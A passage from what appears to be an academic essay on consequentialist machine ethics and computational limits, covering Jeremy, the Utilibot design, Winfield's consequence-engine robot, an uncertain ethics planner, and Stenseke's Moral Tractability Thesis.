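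The definitions also leave out part of the computation. They count the work of simulating the machine's groups, but the formula for judging a course of action uses the true states of all the entities, and the work of obtaining those isn't counted. In the care home, the robot that groups residents by floor still judges its actions using the drug's exact effect on each resident. Breadth therefore limits whom the machine can treat differently, but never causes it to overlook anyone. Kanwal and colleagues introduce breadth as the range of beings an agent takes into account, such as outgroups, animals or future generations. But their formal model requires every entity to belong to some group, so it doesn't represent a machine that ignores insects.

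### Moral theories as strategies

Kanwal and colleagues use the framework to reinterpret moral theories as strategies suited to different demands. They call the following mapping a caricature.

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | How it evaluates or restricts acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | high | moderate | adds up welfare |
| Deontology | moderate | moderate | excludes acts that break a rule |
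| Contractualism | low | high | looks at whoever fares worst |
| Virtue ethics | very low | none | follows learned dispositions |
| Care ethics | local | moderate | values relationships near the agent |

Much of this is plausible as an account of computation. Rules reduce the number of plans to examine, and learned dispositions shift computation earlier, as in Stenseke and Balkenius's experiment with stored rules. The framework also explains how two agents with the same values can disagree. In the care home, one robot would treat everyone and another would treat nobody, although both have the same goal.

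The theories themselves need not be approximations to a single standard. Suppose one option gives two people welfare of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. A utilitarian prefers the first because its total is 11 rather than 10, while someone who maximizes the welfare of the worst-off person prefers the second. Both calculations are trivial, so more computation would not remove the disagreement. Similarly, a deontologist who refuses to push the man off the footbridge in the trolley problem isn't trying to save computation.

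The measure of regret is not neutral either, because its ground truth is a discounted sum of welfare, which the utilitarian strategy maximizes up to the horizon. The other theories are therefore judged by how much a consequentialist would approve of their results. Kanwal and colleagues say they don't argue for any particular theory, and they allow that some disagreements concern welfare itself. They also give little evidence for matching theories to situations, since their one numerical example compares horizons and groupings but not moral theories.

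### Depth without knowledge

Kanwal and colleagues assume that the machine finds the best plan its representation allows, and that it has the correct welfare function and a correct model of how the world develops. They list better estimates of these last two as another source of moral progress but set it aside, so all regret in their model comes from the choice of groups and depth. Under these assumptions, a long enough horizon brings the machine's evaluation as close to the true value as the designer wants, and the discounting bound gives the horizon required. With a budget of a million and all constants set to 1, an allowed error of 1 leaves a breadth of about 2,180 for a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 145 for 0.999.

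In a chaotic system, simulating more steps stops helping once the initial error has grown too large, and the machine would do better to use its resources for measurement. The framework has no term for resources used this way. A machine also could not calculate its regret for the bednets, because it would need to know the long-run effects it is unsure about. The care-home robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. If nobody has discovered that the painkiller damages weak hearts, the robot will still give the drug to all four residents, even if it simulates a thousand steps for each.

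## Machines built to predict consequences

The care-home robot is imaginary, but researchers have built or designed several machines that choose acts by their consequences. In each case, people did part of the work in advance, and this often included predicting the outcomes.

### Adding up what the user predicts

Jeremy is a program that advises people which act is right according to classic utilitarianism, applied to likely rather than actual outcomes. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe it in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. The user names an act and a person it affects, then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. The user repeats this for every person and every act. The program converts the levels of pleasure to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the levels of likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It then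 computes

score of an act = Σ pleasureᵢ × likelihoodᵢ, summed over the people affected

and recommends the act with the highest score. Someone might describe the delivery example to it like this:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Park | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program does six multiplications here, one for each person under each act. The user has already listed the options, identified the people affected, and predicted and valued the outcomes.

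A fuller version of Bentham's arithmetic multiplies intensity, duration and probability. Jeremy has no separate entry for duration, so the user has to allow for it when choosing a level of pleasure. For two very likely pleasures (probability 0.8), with duration in days, a mild one that lasts a month scores 1 × 30 × 0.8 = 24, and a strong one that lasts a day scores 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the user ignores duration, Jeremy scores them 0.8 and 1.6, which reverses their order.

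The scales are also too coarse for rare harms, and a faster computer would not fix this. The lowest likelihood is 0.2, so a one-in-a-million chance of death scores −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. An even chance that Ben has to wait scores −0.5, which is worse.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that a machine can follow this theory at least as well as a person who has the same data. It can do the arithmetic strictly and impartially, and an ideal version could consider every possible act, though Jeremy compares only the acts its user enters.

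They later stopped using the sum for ethical reasons, since it can permit killing one person to save several. Their next program, MedEthEx, advises health workers whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It learned a rule from four cases on which ethicists agree, and this rule covered the other 14 possible cases. People still have to supply the predictions, for example by entering −2 for an act that will probably lead to severe but preventable harm.

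### A design for a robot that predicts for itself

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) presents a design for a household robot that would make its own predictions. The first version would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter while monitoring one resident's health through a wearable sensor. Two Bayesian networks would track the resident's condition and the dangers in the home, such as the chance of a fall on a wet floor. A third network would add the robot's possible acts and the values of their outcomes to the model. A planner would treat the whole model as a Markov decision process and compute the best policy.

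Values run from −1,000 for death to 1,000 for ideal vital signs, and a temperature of 104°F might count as −800. Cloos recognized that nobody could enter a value for every combination of readings, so he proposed valuing each reading separately and combining the results. With five readings at ten levels each, the designer would enter 50 values instead of 100,000. But low blood pressure and a fast pulse can be more alarming together than either is alone, so the designer would still have to find such combinations and enter values for them.

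Separate values don't reduce the number of states the planner has to consider. Five readings with ten levels each give 100,000 states for the resident. Ten yes-or-no facts about the kitchen raise the total to about 100 million, and a second resident with the same five readings raises it to about ten trillion. Policy iteration, the method Cloos chose, evaluates a policy in every state, improves it, and repeats. He put off including a second person until the third version of the robot.

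The probabilities would come from experts, case studies and statistics, and the robot would adjust them as it observed the resident. Its choices could therefore be no better than the model it started with. Cloos lists giving aspirin to someone who is having a stroke among the robot's "non-threatening actions". Aspirin can worsen strokes caused by bleeding in the brain, so doctors normally check for bleeding first. If the network had no variable for bleeding, the robot could compute the best policy for its model and still harm the patient.

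### Simulating thirty acts every half-second

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built and tested a robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts the outcomes of possible acts before the robot carries one out. The robot, A, is a small wheeled machine that drives to a goal in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres while avoiding a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, H, stands in for a person. H can't detect the hole and drives straight towards it, but it swerves when something gets in its way, so A can keep H out of the hole by driving into its path.

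The engine repeats the following loop:

1. It receives the positions and headings of the robots from a tracking system.
2. It takes one act from a list and simulates the next ten seconds, with A carrying out the act and H continuing straight ahead.
3. It rates how dangerous the result is for each robot.
4. After doing this for every act on the list, it passes the ratings to A's controller, which selects an act.
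5. Half a second after the loop began, it starts again with new measurements.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the ratings with four acts and a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Act | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an act that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the act that is least dangerous for the person, which here is a slow collision. Adding the two dangers would lead to the same choice, since 8 is the lowest total, but the robot doesn't add them. If an act lowered the danger to the person from 4 to 3 and raised the danger to the robot from 0 to 10, the robot would choose it, although the total would rise from 4 to 13.

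In the experiments, the engine had more acts to choose from. The simulator ran about 600 times as fast as real time, so in half a second it could simulate 30 acts for ten seconds each. Each act was a move to a point on a 6-by-5 grid covering one square metre around the hole and the goal. Covering the whole arena as densely would have taken about 120 points and two seconds per decision. Simulating each act for 20 seconds would have cut the number of acts that fit in half a second to 15.

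The paper gives A's maximum speed as 1 metre per second, but also states that A moves at most 1 metre in ten seconds. The second figure must be right, because at 1 metre per second A would have crossed the arena in about two seconds, and a typical run took about 15.

The designers supplied the simulator's model of the world, including the position of the hole, so A could not respond to changes in its surroundings. They also supplied the list of acts and the danger ratings, and added a term that draws A towards a robot in danger, which made A react faster. According to Robohub, the engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and blocks acts it rates as bad.

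In every run, A avoided the hole when it was alone and diverted H from the hole when H was present. The engine's assumption that H drives in a straight line was slightly wrong, but each new measurement corrected the error, which shrank as A came closer.

### Why the robot failed with two

In a third trial, A faced two robots, H and H2, which started at the same distance from the hole and drove towards it. A saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014) that is also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. These counts match the paper's figures of 58% for saving at least one and 9% for saving both.

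A had enough time to save one robot, but it often started towards one, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time. Winfield calls this dithering. The engine does not store its last choice, and it rates all the acts again every half-second. When H and H2 are in equal danger, a tiny change in their measured positions can reverse the ranking. Each simulation assumes that A will carry out the act for ten seconds, although the engine may choose a different act after half a second. The prediction that driving towards H will save H is therefore correct only if A keeps driving towards H.

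A's successes were partly due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected the danger to one of them first. A then saved that robot, and in three runs it had time to reach the other.

Updating more often would not have helped by itself, because A could then have changed direction more often. The engine could have simulated sequences of two acts, including saving H first and then H2. But 30 acts form 900 sequences if A may repeat an act, and at ten simulated seconds each, they would take 15 seconds to compute. In the failed run that Winfield and colleagues show in detail, A had missed its chance after 10.5 seconds. A remedy that needs much less computation is to make A keep its target unless another act is better by a clear margin, which adds one comparison per decision.

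Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the robots H and H2, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. A rule that makes A keep the target it has chosen is easier to justify, since it doesn't favour either robot.

### Learning the values by trying each act

In Stenseke and Balkenius's experiment with stored rules, the environment gave each act a fixed value. The agents had no simulator and learned an act's value by performing it. One agent compared all its recorded values each time, another stored the best act as a rule, and a satisficer repeated the first act it found with a positive value. Each agent made 300 decisions.

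Suppose the available acts are worth −20, 3 and 38, and the satisficer tries them in that order. It performs the first act once, then switches to the second and keeps choosing it from then on. In the experiment, this algorithm was much faster than comparing all the recorded values each time, but it got worse results. All three algorithms came close to their long-run averages after about 100 decisions.

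Stored rules reduced computation by a factor of twenty in the experiment, and the reduction grows with the number of acts. Without stored rules, the agent goes through the list of acts twice per decision, once to look for untried acts and once to find the highest value. It therefore takes about 20 steps to choose among ten acts and about 200 to choose among a hundred, while looking up a rule takes about one step in either case.

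Because the values never changed and didn't depend on chance, one trial was enough to learn each of them. If Ben were on the pavement only half the time, one trip wouldn't be enough to learn the pavement's value. Stenseke and Balkenius note that in a real system, such as a self-driving car, the time needed to compare outcomes may be trivial next to the resources needed for training.

### Looking back from every outcome

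Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that most programs in machine ethics either assume that outcomes are certain or maximize expected utility. Their planner handles uncertain outcomes and several moral theories at once. It uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which the agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome.

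The example is about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In a small version of the case, new insulin arrives in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour if he waits, so he survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Each death has a value of −10.

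An outcome counts against a plan under a given theory if two conditions hold:

1. Some other plan has a possible outcome that is better by that theory.
2. That other plan was also better in expectation by that theory.

The second condition prevents criticism based only on hindsight. If Hal takes the insulin and dies anyway, this outcome doesn't count against his plan under a utilitarian theory, because waiting had a lower expected utility. For each theory, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that count against a plan. The sum over all theories is the plan's "non-acceptability", and the planner chooses a plan with the lowest. Here are the results for a utilitarian theory and an absolute ban on stealing, with equal rank:

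| Plan | Expected utility | Counts against it: utility | Counts against it: ban | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −8.4 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Take the insulin | −5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The planner therefore selects the plan in which Hal waits. Without the ban, it would select the one in which he takes the insulin. Retrospection makes a difference only when the planner considers theories other than utility. With utility as the only theory, the procedure always selects the plans with the highest expected utility. No outcome counts against such a plan, because no other plan was better in expectation. Every other plan has at least one outcome that counts against it, because the best outcome of a plan with a higher average must be better than the worst outcome of a plan with a lower one.

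Kolker and colleagues divided their experiment into 20 steps of ten minutes each. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin and a 20% chance of being caught on his way to Carla's house. Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step without her insulin. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another counts only Carla's.

| Theories | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability | Running time |
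|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla ranked equally | take the insulin | 0.109 | 52 ms |
| Carla ranked first | wait | 0 | 53 ms |
| Hal ranked first | take the insulin | 0 | 66 ms |
| Hal and Carla ranked equally, with a ban on stealing | take the insulin | 0.237 | 70 ms |

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 in the first row comes from outcomes in which Hal takes the insulin and dies anyway. Their second condition rules this out, because no other plan gave Hal better prospects. The number fits Carla's risk instead. Her expected utility is about −1.1, which corresponds to an 11% chance of death if a death counts as −10.

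The ban on stealing adds 0.128, the chance that Hal survives two steps and isn't caught (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). In this version, he breaks the law only if he lives long enough to take the insulin, and waiting means almost certain death, so taking it remains the better plan. In the two-hour version, he takes the insulin at once, so the ban counts against every outcome. Changing the timing in the model can therefore reverse the verdict, even if the ban stays the same.

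The planner can also work within a budget for ordinary goals, which excludes plans whose expected cost is too high. Without a budget, a program that manages investments ethically might give to charity until the business is bankrupt.

All running times, including those with a budget or a milder ban, were between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, averaged over five runs. But the model has only 286 combinations of a state and a time. Without a budget, the search examined 243 of them, so its shortcuts avoided only 43. The number of possible histories can grow much faster. If each of 20 steps has two possible outcomes, a plan has about a million histories, and comparing each with every history of another such plan takes about 10¹² comparisons. Kolker and colleagues expect the method to need exponential time and memory, and recommend it for small problems. They suggest looking only a few steps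 ahead or sampling the histories.

### Where the predictions came from

The five systems differ most in who or what provides the outcomes:

| System | Source of the options | Source of the outcomes | What the program works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | the user | the user's estimates | a sum for each act |
| Utilibot (design only) | a list of household tasks | probabilities from experts, adjusted by observation | the resident's condition and the best policy |
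| Consequence engine | a grid of about 30 points | simulation with a hand-written model | the danger of each act |
| Stenseke and Balkenius's agents | the environment | trying each act | the best recorded value |
| Kolker and colleagues' planner | the designers | probabilities from the designers | possible plans and what counts against them |

Someone who doesn't know the probabilities can train a program on records of past events, as developers do with language models. Such a program may predict accurately what will happen next and still be wrong about the effects of an act. In the earlier weather example, Ben goes out on 20% of rainy days but on 50% of all days. Suppose human couriers have taken the pavement only when it rained, so Ben had to wait on 20% of their pavement trips. A program trained on their records learns this figure. If a robot now takes the pavement every day, Ben will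 have to wait on 50% of days.

If Ben's welfare counts double, each wait lowers a route's value by 8. Based on the records, the robot values the pavement at 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 8.4 and chooses it over the park, which is worth 7. But the pavement's true average value is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6, so the park is the better route.

The designers could find the mistake by assigning the robot's routes by coin toss for a while and comparing the program's predictions with the results. This would test what happens when the robot takes a route, rather than what usually happens when couriers choose one. Testing the program on more of the couriers' records would not reveal the mistake, because its figure of 20% would be correct for those trips. If the records include the weather, the program can predict separately for wet and dry days, but it cannot learn about pavement trips on dry days because the records contain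 none.

A learned predictor can also be slower than a hand-written simulator. The consequence engine had a sixtieth of a second to run each ten-second rollout. If a large learned model takes one second per rollout, the 18,445 rollouts needed for an error of at most 0.01 would take about five hours in sequence.

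## Does intractability rule out a consequentialist machine?

A robot that spent five hours on rollouts would deliver a cold lunch. It could run fewer rollouts or follow a fixed rule, but then it might miss the best route. This suggests a general argument against consequentialist machines:

1. A consequentialist machine must find the best option open to it.
2. Finding the best option is intractable.
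3. The machine can't rely on approximations.
4. Therefore no machine can be consequentialist.

Stenseke draws a weaker conclusion from similar premises. He reviews hardness results for planning, prediction, games, logic and learning, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". A perfect machine would quickly find the best answer in every case. One that failed once in a million cases would not be perfect, but it could still be consequentialist. Chess programs beat every human player, even though nobody has worked out the best opening move. Stenseke's conclusion also covers machines that follow duties or learn virtues, so it gives designers no reason to prefer those. He advises developers to aim for the best results that limited resources allow, which a consequentialist machine can do.

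Much of Stenseke's case rests on two unproved assumptions, that P and NP differ and that the extended Church–Turing thesis is true. The thesis holds that no physical computer is more than polynomially faster than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Stenseke writes that his conclusion holds if the thesis is false, but he must mean true, because if it were false, some future computer might solve the hard problems quickly.

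### Criterion and procedure

The usual reply to the first premise is that consequentialism doesn't require anyone to search for the best option. Critics had argued that act utilitarianism fails because people who try to apply it run into practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. For example, the fastest route to hospital is the one that takes the least time, but a driver with a bleeding passenger shouldn't compare every route before setting off.

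Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, considers this reply, that consequentialists should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, when discussing the charge that consequentialism defeats itself. The charge is that people who try to apply consequentialism may predictably do worse than if they followed another theory. Ord notes that the reply might mean giving up calculation altogether. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, associates the resulting view, called indirect utilitarianism, with the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. By this standard, a robot that follows ten simple rules and never predicts anything could be the machine a consequentialist should build.

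This rescues the theory, but the machine still needs a procedure that its designers have reason to trust. Finding the best possible procedure would require an even larger search. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, and the designers would have to judge each one across all the situations it might encounter.

They can instead test a few procedures and keep the one with the best results. If they estimate each procedure's average value to within 0.01, the one they pick is at most 0.02 worse than the best one they tested. They don't need to know the best act in any test case, only how well each procedure's acts turned out. This gives them a reason to trust the procedure as long as the test cases resemble real ones and the scores include the effects that matter.

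Some philosophers doubt that consequentialism can apply to procedures in the way it applies to acts. *Global consequentialism* is the view that consequentialism applies to everything, including rules, motives and climates. The blog post *Ord on global consequentialism* (2009) objects that people can disagree about whether the best act is the right one, but that there is no comparable dispute about climates or decision procedures. This objection matters little for machines, because installing a procedure is an act by the designer, which a consequentialist can judge by its results.

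### Settling for good enough

Another way to reject the first premise is to let the machine satisfice, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough. Satisficing is awkward as a moral view. If the delivery robot has already worked out that the pavement is worth 8 and the park 7, a threshold of 5 permits it to choose the park, although choosing the pavement would take no further effort. If satisficing is used only as a rule for when to stop searching, the robot can still take the best option it has found.

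The designer can derive the threshold from the cost of searching. Suppose that the values of options are spread evenly between 0 and 100, that the machine can examine as many as it likes, and that each examination costs 2. If the best option so far is worth *x*, examining one more improves on it by an average of

(100 − *x*)² / 200

This is 8 when *x* is 60, so the machine should continue. At 80 the average improvement is 2, which equals the amount lost by examining another option. The machine should therefore accept the first option worth at least 80. On average, it examines five options, loses 10 by searching, and takes an option worth 90, for a net result of 80. If it waited for an option worth at least 99, it would examine 100 on average and lose 200 to get one worth 99.5. A maximizer that accounts for the losses from its own search therefore behaves like a satisficer, though it needs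 a reasonable estimate of how the values are distributed.

### When there is no best plan

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that outside simplified problems there is usually no best plan to find. Suppose an office robot has to take a document to either of two offices, and delivering it to the first is worth 8 and to the second 7. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery might be worth 10, which is better than only delivering to the first. But delivering to the first office and recharging is worth 11. If the robot can always add another useful errand, every plan has a better competitor, so a rule that permits only the best plan permits none.

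Pollock argues against forbidding plans that combine unrelated errands, because some good plans do this. For example, an agent with a one-ton truck and a ton each of gold and silver to deliver may do best to make two trips, even though the two deliveries are separate goals.

Plans that cover the rest of the agent's existence can't be extended, but they are too large to construct. Pollock therefore proposes comparing "master plans", which combine all the plans that the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. A master plan made up of 30 ten-step plans contains 300 instructions, whereas a plan for every combination of 300 yes-or-no conditions would need about 10⁹⁰. When the office robot considers a new errand, it can compare the expected value of its master plan with and without that errand. The comparison also reveals conflicts, such as an errand that would drain the battery that another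 plan needs.

Pollock's argument depends on plans having no fixed limit on length. If the robot can choose only among plans of at most 50 steps, with each step drawn from a finite list of acts, one plan must be at least as good as all the others. But designers choose such limits for convenience, so the best plan within them isn't necessarily what consequentialism requires. Comparing master plans is still a consequentialist way to choose, even though it doesn't identify a best plan.

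### Hard problems with easy cases

The second premise, that finding the best option is intractable, usually rests on worst-case results, and particular cases can be far easier. In an example from Pollock, a table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. The agent earns $100 for each block it removes and pays $2 for each push. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy, and nobody can see which ones are. A push always removes a block that isn't greasy, but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The agent has 300 turns, with one push per turn, and between turns it can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

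Treated as a general planning problem, this puzzle has more than 10⁷⁴³ possible states of knowledge. Pollock reports that none of the planning programs he had surveyed could solve it, but everyone he asked quickly found the answer. The best plan is to push each button once and never look. The first push on a block removes it with probability 0.55, so it earns an average of 55 − 2 = $53. A block that remains after a push must be greasy, so pushing again earns an average of at most 10 − 2 = $8. Since there are as many blocks as turns, no other plan can do better.

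Exponential growth also doesn't matter if the input is small. Five possible treatments give only 32 combinations, which a care robot can check one by one. Conversely, a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable but is useless even when *n* is 10.

Stenseke also points out that some NP-hard problems are hard in only one parameter. One example is the earlier problem of the host who wants to invite as many people as possible from a list on which some pairs refuse to meet. Say the list has 1,000 names, and leaving out ten would be enough to separate every such pair. The host picks any pair who refuse to meet. At least one of the two has to stay away, so the host tries leaving out each in turn, then does the same with another remaining pair. After ten choices, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities to check, compared with about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten people from 1,000. That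 maximum doubles with each additional person who must stay away, while a longer list only makes each check take longer.

This method is useless if 600 people have to stay away. Stenseke warns that many real problems have no identifiable structure that a program could exploit. Hardness theorems don't show whether this is true of a care home or a road junction, but designers can often find out by running a method with a time limit on realistic cases. If a problem has no useful structure, people can't solve it reliably either. Stenseke himself says that the difficulty of predicting a changing world may reveal more about the world than about the limits of computers.

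### How close is close enough?

A machine that can't find the best option may still be able to guarantee one close to it. The host can very quickly go through the list, crossing out both people whenever two who are still on it refuse to meet. At least one person from each such pair had to go anyway, so this method leaves out at most twice as many people as necessary. If 10 absences are enough, the host loses at most 20 people and invites at least 980. If 500 are needed, the host might end up crossing out everyone.

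Stenseke objects to approximation because the guaranteed distance from the best solution can be arbitrarily large. If the best solution to a dilemma has a value of 100, the best approximation might reach only 50. Someone then has to justify accepting the gap, and the acceptable gap may differ from case to case. He adds that saying morality requires only permissible acts doesn't help, because the designer must then justify the threshold for permissibility.

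The meaning of a gap between a plan and the best one also depends on what the machine measures, such as survivors or deaths. Suppose that 1,000 people are in danger and the best plan saves 990. A method guaranteed to come within a factor of two of the best plan might save only 495 people if the guarantee applies to survivors, but would save at least 980 if it applies to deaths, since at most 20 people would die.

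Some problems have no fast approximation of this kind. In Stenseke's example, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and any unwatched child may get up to mischief. Deciding whom to watch at each moment is an instance of a PSPACE-hard problem. Even determining whether the best achievable reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard in general. A method that always achieved some fixed fraction of the best reward would answer this question, because its reward would be above zero exactly when the best reward is. But approximation becomes possible if the number of babysitters on duty only has to be right on average, not at every moment.

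A machine that can't guarantee the best answer can still improve its answer for as long as it has time. In 1988 the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy called such methods anytime algorithms. Such a program keeps the best answer found so far and returns it when interrupted. Its designers can record how its results improve with time on test cases, and use this to estimate how good its answer will be after one second or after ten.

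### When to stop computing

A consequentialist has a way to answer Stenseke's demand for a justification. An error is acceptable if reducing it further would do less good than the time and computation could do elsewhere. The statistician I. J. Good called it type II rationality to maximize expected utility while counting the cost of deliberation. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a method for programs that treat each computation as an act with consequences of its own:

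value of a computation = expected value of the act chosen afterwards − value of the act the machine would choose now − cost of the delay

Suppose the robot estimates the value of one route at 8 and another at 7. It could run a detailed simulation of the second route, which would change that estimate to 11 with probability 0.2 or to 6 with probability 0.8. If the estimate rises to 11, the robot switches routes and gains 3. Otherwise it keeps its first choice. The simulation therefore improves the result by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average. Suppose also that every ten seconds of delay lowers the result by 0.1.

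| Possible new estimates for the second route | Duration | Average gain | Cost of delay | Value of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (20%) or 6 (80%) | 10 seconds | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 11 (20%) or 6 (80%) | 2 minutes | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 7.5 (50%) or 6.5 (50%) | 10 seconds | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the simulation makes the estimate more accurate but can't change the robot's choice, so running it wastes time. If lives depend on the choice and the values are a million times as large, even the two-minute simulation is well worth the delay. So the acceptable error varies from case to case, as Stenseke says, but one principle explains why.

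Working out the value of a simulation also takes time. The robot could first work out whether that is worthwhile, but this would take time too, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald avoid this regress by using quick estimates, for example by considering one computation at a time and assuming that the machine will act immediately afterwards. Such estimates can miss the value of computations that are useful only in combination. Suppose that two simulations will each raise or lower the estimate of 7 by 0.75, with equal chances. Neither alone can lift it above 8, so a robot that considers them one at a time will run neither. But with probability 1/4 both raise it, to 8.5, so the pair is worth 0.125 before accounting for the time they take.

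At some point the machine has to follow a rule for allocating its time without first calculating whether to follow it. The designers can choose this rule by testing several in advance. The machine may therefore still deliberate well, even though the regress prevents it from justifying every step of its deliberation.

More computation can also make results worse when several agents reason about one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If two fully rational players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, they defect in the last, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every round. Stenseke cites Abraham Neyman's 1985 result that cooperation can be stable between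 players whose memories are too small to count the rounds.

### Do rules avoid the problem?

A machine that looks up the right act in a table needs only one step, but Stenseke points out that it has to recognize which situation it is in, and the act in the table has to be appropriate every time that situation occurs. For a self-driving car, "Do not harm others" means roughly the same as "avoid collisions", but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways. Doing nothing may also be the easiest way for a machine to obey the rule.

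The golden rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", is simple, but some versions of it need more information than others. In one version, the agent compares each possible act only with its own preferences, which is quick. But a judge who doesn't want to go to prison could then never send anyone there. In another version, the agent considers everyone's preferences. Stenseke calculates that this would take 80 billion checks for two acts, five preferences per person and 8 billion people. A fast computer could do this in a couple of minutes. The difficulty, as with the sum of welfare, is finding out all those preferences.

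A machine could also learn its rules from examples. Stenseke uses a standard formula for the number of random examples that is enough:

*n* = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of rules the machine considers, ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the chance of ending up with a rule whose error rate is higher than ε. The formula assumes that one of these rules is correct. Suppose a car has 20 yes-or-no facts about the road and has to learn when to brake. If the correct rule is a single list of conditions that must all hold, such as "a child is near and the road is wet", there are 3²⁰ possible rules, because each fact must be true, must be false or doesn't matter. About 2,500 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If the designers assume nothing about the form of the rule, the formula gives about 73 million examples.

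Stenseke reports that finding a rule that fits the examples is also hard if the rule consists of two such lists joined by "or" and the machine must express what it learns in that form. It becomes easy again if the machine may use another suitable form. He concludes that the main problem in moral learning is justifying the assumptions that make it work, rather than the amount of computation.

A rule that has worked well so far may also keep the machine from finding something better. Stenseke calls reliance on such a rule "optimistic conservatism". Hare distinguished an intuitive level of moral thinking, at which people follow simple principles, from a critical level, at which they examine those principles. A machine with both levels has to decide when to stop following a rule and start calculating, which again depends on the value of computation.

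Stenseke therefore rejects the general claim that duty-based ethics takes less computation than consequentialism. A machine that only looks up its designers' labels avoids intractability, but designers could just as well give a consequentialist machine a stored list of the acts with the best results.

### The Moral Tractability Thesis

Stenseke proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", that moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought are subject to the limits of tractable computation. The thesis is descriptive in that it restricts which theories of human moral thinking are plausible. It is also normative, in that a moral theory meant to guide an agent should set only problems the agent has the resources to solve. Stenseke presents this as a computational counterpart of "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.

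Whether this counts against consequentialism depends on what "can" means in the principle that "ought" implies "can". Suppose a robot needs a drug from a locked safe. The code is the smaller of the two prime factors of a 600-digit number printed on the door, and no existing computer could find it in time. The robot is able to press any sequence of keys, including the correct one, but not to work out which sequence is correct. The principle allows a duty to enter the code if "can" refers only to pressing the keys, but rules it out if "can" also requires a way to find the right ones.

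Switching from actual to expected value doesn't fully avoid this problem. The number on the door determines the code, so a perfect reasoner would give the correct code a probability of 1 and find that entering it has the highest expected value. A real robot that can't complete the calculation has to treat the answer as uncertain, much as it treats the weather.

Stenseke's thesis uses the more demanding sense of "can", but he applies the thesis to theories only insofar as they are meant to guide action. A consequentialist who offers only a criterion of rightness can therefore accept the thesis. One who also wants to guide the robot can tell it to choose the best option it is able to find, such as calling a locksmith.

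The thesis also bears on responsibility. If a machine causes harm, investigators can ask whether it lacked the time, memory or knowledge to do better. A robot with half a second to choose among a billion plans differs from one with an hour to choose among ten. Formal tractability is a poor guide to what a machine could have done, because a problem can be intractable in general but easy at the size the machine faced. Stenseke allows for this by counting problems that are hard in only one parameter as tractable, provided that parameter is small.

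### The halting problem

A different argument claims that a machine might never finish deliberating at all. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, uses this result against machines that infer their moral principles from data. He argues as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach new decisions in all circumstances and in the time available.
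2. To guarantee this for a machine, we would need a checker that determines in advance whether the machine will reach a decision.
3. Because of the halting problem, no such checker is possible.
4. So these machines are not moral agents.

Passamonti's example is a military drone on its way to bomb enemy aircraft. It has learned to destroy military targets, minimize collateral damage and respect international law. Civilians suddenly gather near the target, and the drone has to decide whether to continue or abort. If its calculation never ends, it carries out the strike without having decided to. He claims that a human operator would always make a decision.

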